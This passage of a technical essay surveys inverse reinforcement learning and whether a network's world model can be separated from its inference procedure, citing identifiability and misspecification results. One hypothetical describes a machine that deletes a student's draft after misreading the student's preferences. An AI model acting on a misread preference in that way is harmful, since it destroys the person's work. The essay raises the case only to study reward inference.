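| Stored answers | 1,048,576 | Looks up the answer instead |

The first four rows differ by only a few symbols, no matter how many tests there are. Running time does not distinguish them either, since each correction takes only a step or two per answer. They are related in the same way as a planner–reward pair and its negation in Proposition 8, although no source makes this comparison.

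Preferring the simplest model can lead to the wrong one even when the inference procedure is known to be exact. The network needs only 21 weights to give its answers, so the answers leave 20 of the model's 41 numbers undetermined. The simplest assumption is that each test makes errors equally often in the sick and the healthy, which takes one number per test instead of two. In the example with two tests, this assumption selects the original model, in which one patient in ten is ill. But, as before, a model in which a third of patients are ill also fits the answers. If that model were true, an observer who preferred the simpler one would underestimate the disease's prevalence by a factor of more than three.

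This small case is a direct example of the claim about people in Conjecture 9. A true model can contain information that is not in the answers, and that information need not take its simplest possible form.

Training may favour some programs over others, though it doesn't search through them in order of length. A tendency towards short programs could explain why a network learned something like a model instead of memorising a million cases. Neither this tendency nor one towards fast programs would help much in choosing between the first four rows of the table.

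Some preferences that engineers build into training would favour a wrong row. Armstrong concludes in his talk that inverse reinforcement learning cannot succeed through *regularization* alone, by which he means favouring simpler solutions. Weight decay, a common form of regularization for networks, adds a small penalty for the sum of the squares of the weights. We can apply it to the earlier training example, where the model's log-odds b and the procedure's correction c had to add up to −ln 9, and the procedure's weight w times the model's evidence λ had to equal ln 4. Exact inference with the true model fits perfectly, and the squares of these four numbers add up to 7.75. The perfect fit with the smallest total, 5.19, sets b equal to c and w equal to λ. In its model, a quarter of patients are ill and the likelihood ratio is 3.2. Its procedure divides the odds by 3 and gives the evidence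 1.18 times its proper weight.

An engineer could penalise only the procedure's departures from exact inference, which are c and the difference between w and 1. The best solution would then contain the true model. But this would work because the engineer had assumed that the network reasons correctly, not because the penalty favours simplicity.

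## Which assumptions recover a reward from behaviour?

An observer who wants to infer a driver's reward from the driver's behaviour has to assume something about how the driver plans. The assumption can be as strong as an exact formula for the driver's choices, or as weak as the claim that drivers prefer to avoid collisions. A stronger assumption lets the observer recover more of the reward if it is true, but it is more likely to be false.

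### Assuming a formula for the driver's choices

Apart from perfect rationality, the most common assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ). Q(a), the action's value, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The positive number λ measures how erratic the agent is. When λ is near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action.

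Suppose the driver takes the coast road on 69% of mornings and the motorway on the other 31%. Then

0.69 / 0.31 = exp[(Q(coast) − Q(motorway)) / λ]

so the coast road is worth λ ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8λ more than the motorway. A driver who never made a mistake would show only which road was better, but one who sometimes takes the worse road also shows by how much.

The frequencies do not determine λ, but because the formula requires λ to be positive, changing it only changes the units of the reward. A negative λ would give the negated planner, and the same 69% would then mean that the driver prefers the motorway.

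A more serious difficulty is that Q combines what the driver enjoys now with what comes later. Suppose each road ends at a different car park, where the journey is over. Let d be how much more the driver enjoys the coast road than the motorway, and e how much more the driver likes the car park at its end. With λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9,

d + 0.9e = 0.8

The driver may enjoy the coast road and not care where it ends (d = 0.8, e = 0), or dislike the road but put up with it for the car park (d = −1, e = 2).

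Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits a policy of this kind. Their agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which leads to almost the same formula. They prove that for any function v, the reward

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − β E[v(s′)]

produces the policy π, where β is the discount factor and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. Here v(s) is the value of being in state s, and the policy does not constrain it at all. With ten junctions, v has ten free numbers, exactly the ten that an observer who knows the planner still lacks.

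One way to supply these numbers is by convention. Kang describes one convention from econometrics and one from machine learning. An economist might set the reward for one particular turn to zero at every junction. This gives a unique answer, but it is correct only if that turn is worth the same everywhere. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular methods in effect give every state the same value, which amounts to assuming that the agent doesn't look ahead.

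Evidence from a second driver can supply the missing numbers. Suppose this driver has the same wants but a discount factor of 0.5, and takes each road half the time. Then d + 0.5e = 0. Subtracting this from the first driver's equation gives 0.4e = 0.8, so e = 2 and d = −1. Both drivers dislike the coast road, but the more patient one uses it more because they give the car park more weight.

Cao and colleagues' result for two environments also covers two discount factors. With ten junctions and three turns at each, comparing the two agents gives 30 equations for 20 unknown values, which is usually enough to fix the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if one set of state bonuses in the first environment and another in the second would change the reward in exactly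 the same way.

The two agents' discount factors also have to differ enough. If the second driver's discount factor were 0.88, they would take the coast road on 68.1% of mornings. An observer who measured 67.1% would conclude that e was 4.3 instead of 2. If the second driver's discount factor were 0.5, an error of the same size would change the estimate only to 2.1. The observer must also know both discount factors and be sure that the two drivers want the same things.

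A single agent may be enough if it faces a deadline. At the last step, the only future consequence is a final reward, so if the observer knows that reward, the agent's choice shows its immediate preferences. Its earlier choices then show how it values what comes later. Cao and colleagues prove that this works if the reward doesn't change over time and the agent's actions can lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

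### What a slightly wrong planner costs

No assumed planner describes a person exactly, so it matters which errors in it are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They count an inferred reward as correct if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward in the environment where the agent was observed. A stricter test requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

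| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the order of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the order may be wrong even if the planner is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong λ |
| Maximises reward plus entropy | No simple description | A wrong λ |

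The Boltzmann assumption does not account for systematic mistakes, though it seems to allow for much else. At the first of the three junctions, the driver who overestimates the traffic scores the motorway at −0.6 instead of −0.3, and correctly scores the coast road at −0.5. With λ = 0.1, the driver takes the coast road on 73% of mornings. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the coast road is better by 0.1, when it is worse by 0.2.

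The tolerance is also less useful than it looks, although Skalse and Abate do not draw this conclusion. If the agent takes the best actions most often, a machine can behave optimally in the same environment by copying the agent's most frequent action in each state, without inferring a reward. Inferring the reward would help in a new environment, but Skalse and Abate show that none of the three assumptions, even if exactly right, can guarantee that a reward inferred from behaviour in one environment will work in another.

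They also prove that none of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next. They found this surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. In the car-park example, suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.5 when the driver's is really 0.9. The rewards d = 2.8 and e = −4 fit perfectly, because 2.8 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.8. But at 0.9, these rewards make the coast road worse than the motorway by 0.8.

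Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they began with a worse result. For any set of observed actions, they constructed a person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the assumed planner's in every state, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction works when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. It changes the probabilities only around the exact actions in the data, so the changes are tiny overall but affect all the evidence.

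Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, and they prove a limit on the error for better-behaved planners. Let θ be the list of numbers that define the true reward, and θ̂ the observer's estimate. Then

average of |θ̂ − θ|² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average KL divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the assumed ones, over the states the person visits. The number c measures how sharply the probabilities depend on the reward. The main condition, roughly, is that raising a reward never makes an action first less attractive and then more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

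The limit shows that a better planner tends to give a better reward, but it can be very loose. For a person whose discount factor differs from the assumed one, they show that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference) / [(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)]

With two actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 20. If one person takes the coast road 99% of the time and another takes the motorway 99% of the time, the divergence between them is only 4.5.

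The errors were much smaller in experiments. Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The pad's position was the unknown reward. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The closer the assumed planner was to how people actually flew, the more accurate the inferred pad position was, and small errors in the planner never caused large errors in the inferred reward.

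These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's because the two papers address different questions. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and require exactly the right optimal policies. Hong and colleagues assume that the behaviour would determine the reward uniquely if the observer had the right planner, and in their experiments the reward is a single number. In the car-park example, an observer who already knows that d = −1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 estimates e as 2.25 instead of 2. The error is small because the observer has already ruled out the rewards that would reverse the driver's preference.

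### Choosing from a list of biases

An observer who knows which mistakes people tend to make can include them in the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman took this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015).

One of the biases on their list is *hyperbolic discounting*. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later, some prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. No constant discount factor can explain the switch, because it would shrink both amounts in the same proportion as the delay grew. Dividing each amount by 1 + 0.2 × (days of delay) explains it. A month in advance, the two sums are worth $14.30 and $15.30, but once the thirty days have passed, they are worth $100 and $91.70. If the person's wants have stayed the same, the switch is evidence of a bias.

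*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the true bias isn't on the list. A student starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who knows only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine that acted on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

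A bias that is on the list can make a person easier to understand. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent near a hole could pursue either of two rewards, worth 1 and 4. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one it prefers. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward. Hong and colleagues cite the paper as showing that an observer who knows a person's type of irrationality can sometimes infer more from that person than from an optimal expert.

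Difficult decisions can be informative for a similar reason. Suppose a doctor treats every patient who has more than a 20% chance of being ill. This implies the doctor considers a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously healthy, doctors with very different priorities would make the same decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that greater uncertainty makes such trade-offs easier to identify, and that the exact trade-off can be recovered even from suboptimal decisions.

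Researchers are still extending the list. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deals with biases in what people notice, building on a theory that people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings because their attention is limited. A driver who passes too close to a cyclist may not have seen them, but if we assume that drivers see everything, we would infer that the driver doesn't care.

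### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid listing biases by training a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This still allows the negated planner, so they also assumed either that they already knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person was close to optimal.

They tested both versions on simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids, with rewards or penalties on seven squares on each grid. There were six kinds of agent: one optimal, one short-sighted, two that discounted hyperbolically, and two that misjudged how likely their moves were to go wrong. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve agents in all.

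In the version with known rewards, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 examples of an agent's behaviour together with the agent's reward. They then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained another 1,000 examples. In the version without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples.

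They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned. They also moved the walls and tested how often each planner and reward together predicted the agent's next action.

| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
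| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network started near optimal, then adjusted | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network adjusted from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact rational planner, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The network with the random start predicted the optimal agent's behaviour best, but its inferred reward was almost useless. The reward earned was 2.6% for each of the twelve agents, which suggests that the inferred rewards contained no information about the agents' true rewards. The exact planner predicted behaviour worst, partly because a square often has several equally good moves, yet it recovered the optimal agent's reward almost perfectly. Choosing the method that best predicted behaviour would therefore have given the worst reward, as the impossibility theorem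 would suggest.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helps, but much less than replacing an exact planner with a network hurts. Their full results are more mixed. The exact planner earned more than either learned planner for all six agents without noise, even the biased ones. But it often failed badly for the noisy agents, earning less than 10% for two of them. An observer might do better with an exact planner if they know how erratic a person is, and may be safer with a learned one otherwise.

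These experiments are old and used only simulated agents, but later research has kept the idea of using known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using tasks where the reward is known or can be labelled. This avoids working backwards through an imperfect planner. The method still depends on correct labels, and on people making the same mistakes in new tasks as in the labelled ones. If every label had the wrong sign, the network would learn to infer the opposite of what people want in every task.

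### Assuming only that the agent does fairly well

A weaker assumption limits the agent's regret without specifying how the agent plans. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes several demonstrators, each with a known regret limit, and finds all the rewards under which each one stays within its own limit. It then gives two conditions for recovering the full set of rewards that an ideal demonstrator's behaviour would allow. One requires the demonstrators' behaviour to be close enough to the ideal, and the other requires only that their behaviour cover enough of the possible states and actions.

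In the three-junction journey, taking the coast road twice and then the motorway has a regret of 0.4 if the driver wants to save time and 0.6 if the driver wants to waste it. An observer who knows that the driver's regret is at most 0.5 can therefore conclude that the driver doesn't want to waste time.

However, no limit can rule out a reward under which the driver makes no mistakes. The zero reward and the reward for following the policy always remain, because both have zero regret. A limit of 0.3 would be worse than one of 0.5, because it would exclude the wish to save time but keep these two rewards. The observer also needs another source for the limit, because a record of the driver's journeys does not contain it.

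### Stating a normative assumption directly

Every method so far includes a normative assumption, whether a positive λ, a list of biases, a set of labels or a limit on regret. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking for the smallest set of such assumptions that would let an observer learn the rest from data. They want the set to be small because an observer with a detailed but wrong picture of what someone wants can confidently make disastrous decisions.

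A single modest assumption can be useful. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites a 2017 study by Milliken and Hollinger, who estimated people's skill at a driving task by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable. This assumption would also rule out a negated planner for any driver who usually avoids obstacles. It would not show whether a driver takes the coast road because they love it or because they overestimate the traffic on the motorway.

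To decide whether a driver takes the coast road by mistake or because they like it, an observer might assume that people choose better when they have accurate information. If the driver switches to the motorway after reading a traffic report, the coast road was probably a mistake, but if they still take the coast road, they probably like it. Neither conclusion follows from the behaviour alone. An observer who thought that traffic reports made people anxious and impulsive could draw the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour.

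Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice's poker game, where she calls Bob's bet either to win money or to flatter him by losing. They write a short program for each motive. In the money program, Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the flattery program, she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Alice calls in this hand under both programs, but anyone who reads them can see what she wants in each.

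This reading of the program assumes that its variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose that in the program for love, the number labelled as Alice's chance of winning is really Bob's. Alice then calls when she thinks Bob is likely to lose, so she wants the money and takes his confidence for a bluff. Changing one label reverses her motive without changing what she does, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

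## Which assumptions recover a model from a network's behaviour?

An engineer who builds a network can write the inference procedure and let training fit only the model, which makes the assumption about the procedure true by construction. An observer of drivers can't do this, and neither can someone who studies a finished network. The person studying the network has to assume something else, such as that new information changes only the network's model, or that the network performs its task well.

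### Writing the inference procedure by hand

In the earlier training example, infinitely many combinations of the model's log-odds b and evidence λ with the procedure's correction c and weight w gave perfect answers. An engineer who builds in exact inference fixes c at 0 and w at 1. This leaves only one solution, the true model, in which one patient in ten is ill.

That model needs only two numbers because it assumes that each test errs equally often in the sick and the healthy. Without this assumption, the model in which a third of patients are ill also fits the network's answers under exact inference. But the first test is positive 26% of the time in one model and 65% in the other, so training the network to predict test results as well as the disease rules out the second model. This training didn't help when the inference procedure was unknown, because an unknown procedure could correct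 whatever the model implied.

Even without that extra training, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 16 relative to a negative one in both models. An engineer can rely on what all the fitting models have in common, even if there is no way to choose between them.

Large systems can follow the same principle if engineers train each part for its own job. In the online discussion of whether hand-built probabilistic models are easier to understand than networks, the commenter who favoured separate parts cited a lane-boundary detector, which engineers can train and test on lane boundaries alone. The commenter added that a system that spends most of its computation on inference and planning can probably use a much smaller model, with simpler concepts, than an end-to-end network that performs as well. Giving up end-to-end training may be a serious disadvantage, because it is powerful.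 Engineers can recover some speed by training a fast network to imitate the slow inference, but this brings back part of the original problem.

The post's author agreed that such designs make a system easier to interpret, but saw the difference as one of degree. In either kind of system, most of the work is finding out what the internal parts correspond to in the world. The commenter accepted this for any system that learns its probabilistic model, and thought engineers would handicap a system by not letting it learn one. But the difference seems larger than either of them allowed when the goal is to separate a model from a procedure. A hospital that wrote its own inference code knows that c is 0 and w is 1, even if it is unsure what some of the model's variables stand for.

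### When the model takes over the procedure's work

Fixing the procedure can fail if the model is flexible enough to do the procedure's job, as a thought experiment from physics shows. Suppose we want a model of the world in which we can find particular objects, such as diamonds. We write the laws of motion ourselves, as a simulation of quantum chemistry. We then search for an initial arrangement of particles and for rules that translate the simulated world into our observations. Because we wrote the laws, we expect to find the diamonds by reading the arrangement.

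However, the search only has to find a model that predicts the observations, and a chemistry simulation can simulate a computer. The search may therefore settle on particles that form a computer running a quite different program, with translation rules that read off the computer's output. This program may well predict better, because it can take shortcuts where a direct simulation of the world has to track every particle. The particles would still follow exactly the laws we wrote, but looking for diamonds among them would be pointless because they would represent the computer's parts rather than the matter in the world.

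The same can happen to an inference procedure, although the thought experiment does not mention one. Suppose the engineer has fixed a procedure I that can run any program its model contains. Then for every other procedure g and model x, there is a model M such that I(M) = g(x), namely a program that applies g to x. Fixing the procedure therefore excludes no behaviour that another procedure and model could produce.

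A much weaker procedure can lead to the same problem. Exact inference on an unrestricted model can amount to a lookup table, as it did with the rewritten list of stored answers.

The engineer therefore has to restrict the model as well. If the model requires twenty tests to be independent given the disease, it has too few numbers to store a separate answer for each combination of results. Restrictions work best when the network cannot break them. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same weights at every position, so it cannot learn one rule for the left half of an image and another for the right. Intending a part for some purpose is a much weaker restriction. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who gave networks special memory cells in 1997, noticed that early in training a network tended to use the cells as constant offsets instead of as memory.

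A restriction is also an assumption about the disease. If the tests do interact, the restricted model is false, and training will adjust its parameters to compensate, much as it adjusted Wainwright's models to compensate for an approximate procedure.

### Changing one part and holding the other still

Someone who cannot rebuild the network can still give it new information if it accepts written instructions. Before any new information, the network's answer after one positive result was 0.31. We might tell it that we are using a new test with a likelihood ratio of 9, then report one positive result. Or we might keep the original test and tell the network that it is now being used in a clinic where half of all patients are ill.

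| Decomposition | After one positive result on the new test | After one positive result in the new clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Even prior | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Strong tests, evidence at half weight | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Stored answers | 0.31 | 0.31 |

With exact inference, the new test multiplies prior odds of 1/9 by 9, which gives even odds. At half weight, it multiplies them by only 3. The even-prior procedure also gives the right answer for the new test, but it gives the wrong one in the new clinic. In its model, half of all patients were already ill, so the announcement that half the clinic's patients are ill changes nothing, and the procedure still divides the odds by 9. Neither announcement alone can distinguish all four decompositions, but the two together can.

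This works only if the announcement changes the model as stated and leaves the procedure alone. A network that answers 0.25 may give evidence half weight, or it may reason perfectly but use a likelihood ratio of 3 for the new test instead of the one we announced. More announcements need not help. If the answers always match the square root of the announced ratio, the network may be giving the evidence half weight, or its model may contain the square root of each ratio we announce. In the impossibility proof, an announcement is one more input, and a constant procedure can return the right answer to every input whatever the model is.

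The assumption almost certainly holds for a diagnostic program that reads the prior from a database, but a network trained end to end may have learned to respond to announcements about the prior in any way that reduced its loss.

Psychologists make the same assumption about people when they state the prior and the strength of the evidence in a problem. One common analysis, which goes back to Grether (1980), fits people's answers with the formula

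log-odds = α × log(likelihood ratio) + β × log(prior odds)

Exact inference has α = β = 1, and the half-weight procedure has α = 1/2 and β = 1. When researchers fit the formula to people's answers, both weights are systematically below 1, although the weight on the prior is fairly close to 1. People therefore respond too weakly to the evidence, but this is a fault in their inference only if they accepted the stated figures.

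### When the output is a choice

A doctor who only decides whether to treat reveals less than one who states a probability, because the decision also depends on the costs of being wrong. Treatment is the better choice when

prior odds × likelihood ratio of the results × cost ratio > 1

where the cost ratio says how many times worse it is to miss an illness than to treat someone unnecessarily. Suppose one doctor thinks that one patient in ten is ill and that a missed illness is four times as bad. The prior odds times the cost ratio are then 1/9 × 4 = 4/9. Another doctor thinks that four patients in thirteen are ill, which is odds of 4/9, and that the two errors are equally bad. The two doctors will make the same decision about every patient.

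The ambiguity is general. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, consider a person who gets a noisy measurement x of some quantity s and has to estimate s. An ideal estimate a makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ loss(a, s) × P(x | s) × P(s)

The sum runs over all values of s, and the loss measures how bad it is to answer a when the truth is s. If we multiply the prior P(s) by any positive function of s and divide the loss by the same function, their product and every estimate stay the same. Researchers have relied on such models to recover people's priors and losses from their answers. Acerbi and colleagues warn that several combinations can fit equally well, and propose a way to test what a given experiment could recover, so that researchers can design better experiments. A later preprint, *Identifiability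 of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, contrasts its analysis with the "pessimistic picture" in much of the earlier research.

Experimenters can try to separate a person's prior from their loss. Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012), in *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, asked people to reproduce time intervals. They varied how often each length came up, using distributions that ranged from uniform to highly skewed or two-peaked, and separately varied how they scored errors. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, discuss tests of "Bayesian transfer". In these tests, someone who has learned a prior and a loss separately should be able to use them in new combinations, whereas someone who has only memorised good responses should have to learn each new combination from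 scratch.

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the ambiguity between priors and costs to test whether people learn both or find good responses by trial and error. They trained people on one combination of prior and cost, then switched to another with the same best policy. They call such combinations *metamers*, after colours that look identical but consist of different wavelengths.

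Suppose a doctor moves from a hospital where the first combination is correct to one where the second is. The best policy is the same at both, so a doctor who has only learned when to treat has nothing to relearn. A doctor with a separate prior and cost has to revise both, and may revise one faster than the other. If the prior changes first, the product rises for a while to 4/9 × 4 = 16/9, and the doctor starts treating patients with one positive and one negative result, whom neither hospital should treat. This temporary lapse is evidence that the doctor has a model.

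Sohn and Jazayeri ran two experiments on behaviour that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian theory. The results supported the Bayesian account when people judged time intervals, but not in a visuomotor rotation task, in which people learn to correct for a visual display that is rotated relative to their movements. Good performance had looked much the same whether or not the Bayesian account was right, so the second result shows the risk of inferring a model from performance alone.

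The method also relies on assumptions about when people lapse. Someone who has both a prior and a cost would show no lapse if they revised the two exactly in step, and someone who has neither might still become erratic for a while because the feedback had changed.

### Assuming that the agent succeeds

An observer may know little about how an agent reasons but a good deal about how well it performs. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues show how much the observer can then infer about the agent's model from its behaviour. The model here is a set of transition probabilities, the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another.

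An agent's policy for a single goal would carry too little information to recover a model of its environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that picks one action in each state carries at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, but the environment has 400 free probabilities if each action can lead to five different states. Richens and colleagues therefore study an agent that accepts many goals and has a policy for each.

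A goal in their theorem is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is the maximum *failure rate*. The agent must see the whole state and never choose at random. The environment must have finitely many states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and every state must be reachable from every other.

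Suppose a driver meets these conditions, and the coast road crosses a bridge that is up on 30% of trips. We can discover this figure by offering a choice between two goals:

- turn left now, then meet the raised bridge on at most k of the next ten trips along the coast road;
- turn right now, then meet it on more than k of them.

The driver can't control the bridge, so this is a bet, and the first turn shows which side the driver takes. When k is 2, the first goal has a 38% chance of success, and the driver turns right. When k is 3, its chance is 65%, and the driver turns left. The switch at 3 gives an estimate of 3/10. A driver with a failure rate of one half might switch at 2, 3 or 4.

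Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model. If p is a true probability and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Ten trips require goals of depth 21, for which the bound is 0.14 if the driver is perfect. Even a driver who succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one would reveal how often the bridge is up to within 0.01, but the goals would need 42,000 steps. Rare events are easy to miss, because if the bridge were up on only 1% of trips, the driver would turn left even at k = 0 and the estimate would be zero.

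The result depends on the agent planning ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is perfect only at goals it can reach with its next action reveals nothing about the probabilities. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability.

The competence assumption also rules out the negated planner. A driver who always chose the worse bet would turn left at k = 0, and we would conclude that the bridge was never up.

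### Whose model does the method find?

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent learned a model from a period of random movement, then planned with it. The method used only the agent's choices. The table shows the average error in the probabilities the method recovered, over ten agents for each amount of experience.

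| Depth of goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents. The errors still shrank roughly as the theorem predicts when the agents became able to handle longer goals. This is encouraging because real agents are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions exactly.

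Deeper goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, and a rough calculation suggests why. An agent that spreads 500 steps over 100 combinations of state and action sees each about five times. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 is off by about 0.13 on average with five observations, and by about 0.03 with a hundred. These errors are close to the figures in the bottom row of the table. The method seems to have recovered what the agents believed, including their mistakes, rather than how the environment worked.

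Richens and colleagues prove a matching version of the theorem for an agent whose choices are nearly as good as possible according to its own model, rather than in the real environment. The same method recovers that model with the same bound on the error. This version comes closer to answering the question about a network, but it assumes that the agent has a model and plans fairly well with it, whereas the original assumed only success, which an observer can measure. Decision theorists have long fitted beliefs to behaviour by assuming consistency. Savage's theorem derives an agent's beliefs and wants together, but the agent must rank all its possible actions and obey strict axioms of rationality. The version by Richens and colleagues allows imperfect consistency, but the observer must know the agent's goals.

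The experiment used agents that had an explicit model, so it does not show what the method would find in a network without one. By the theorem, such a network must still contain the information if it is competent enough. This bears on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. Brooks might reply that containing the information is a weak requirement. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would meet it, because one could work out the probabilities from the table. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also note that an agent may know a great deal about its environment and still plan too badly for the method to recover that knowledge.

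Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes several of the conditions. The agent may choose at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. The proof needs this limit because an agent that decided every bet by coin toss would reveal nothing, yet it would still win half the time, which is at least half the best possible rate.

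Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for an agent that doesn't choose at random. We can let the driver choose between two goals, meeting the raised bridge on the next trip or avoiding it on each of the next k trips. The first has a probability of 0.3. The second has a probability of 0.34 when k is 3 and 0.24 when k is 4, so the driver chooses the second goal when k is 3 and the first when k is 4. These two choices show that the probability of meeting the raised bridge on a trip is between 0.28 and 0.32.

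The theorem still holds when the agent cannot see the whole state, so even if every state looks the same, an agent that does well must know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Moving at random is then an excellent strategy, and the agent needs those probabilities only to choose which side of the bet to take. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it might need no model of the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent lost something by taking longer, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

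Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can do well at every goal in their theorem without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other, because transition probabilities generally don't determine this. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in the environment itself must learn about causes. Competence at many goals in one environment therefore implies less about what an agent knows than competence in many environments.

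Competence also doesn't reveal how an agent stores its model. One driver might store the figure for the bridge as 0.3 and use it directly, while another stores 0.6 and halves it before every decision. Both would take the same side of every bet, and the method would return 0.3 for each. Someone who wants an accurate model of the roads can use that figure without knowing how the driver stored it.

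## Does looking inside the network settle the question?

An engineer can read every weight in a network, which nobody can do with a driver's brain. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. Someone with *black-box* access can run the agent in any situation and record what it does. *White-box* access also shows how the agent's parts work and how they connect. *Structured white-box* access adds labels for the parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" or "action selector". A commenter compared the three levels to a program that one can only run, its source code with every name replaced by a random string, and the same code with well-chosen names.

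Complete access to one level gives complete knowledge of that level, but the next level up is still hard to infer. Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works well for inferring mechanism from behaviour, but not for inferring labels from mechanism.

An engineer who opens the diagnostic network from the training example finds two constants of −1.10, which the network adds together. The network also multiplies 1.40 by 0.99, then multiplies the result by the number of positive tests minus the number of negative tests. This rules out a table of stored answers, but it does not show which numbers belong to the model, because that depends on how they are labeled. Under the original labels, the model was wrong about both the disease and the tests, and the procedure corrected it.

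Suppose the engineer instead counts both constants as the prior and takes 1.40 as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the resulting model, one patient in ten is ill and the tests have a likelihood ratio of 4.1, when the true figure is 4. The procedure gives the evidence 0.99 times its proper weight. With these labels, both the model and the inference are almost perfect, though the arithmetic is the same.

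### Why the labels stay ambiguous

Armstrong's example is an agent whose observations feed two modules, "beliefs" and "preferences", which both feed an "action selector". If we erase the labels, we can write anything in their place, even "tuna". We can exclude most labellings by requiring them to fit the diagram, in which two modules take in observations and pass their results to a third. But beliefs and preferences have matching places in that diagram, so we can still swap their labels.

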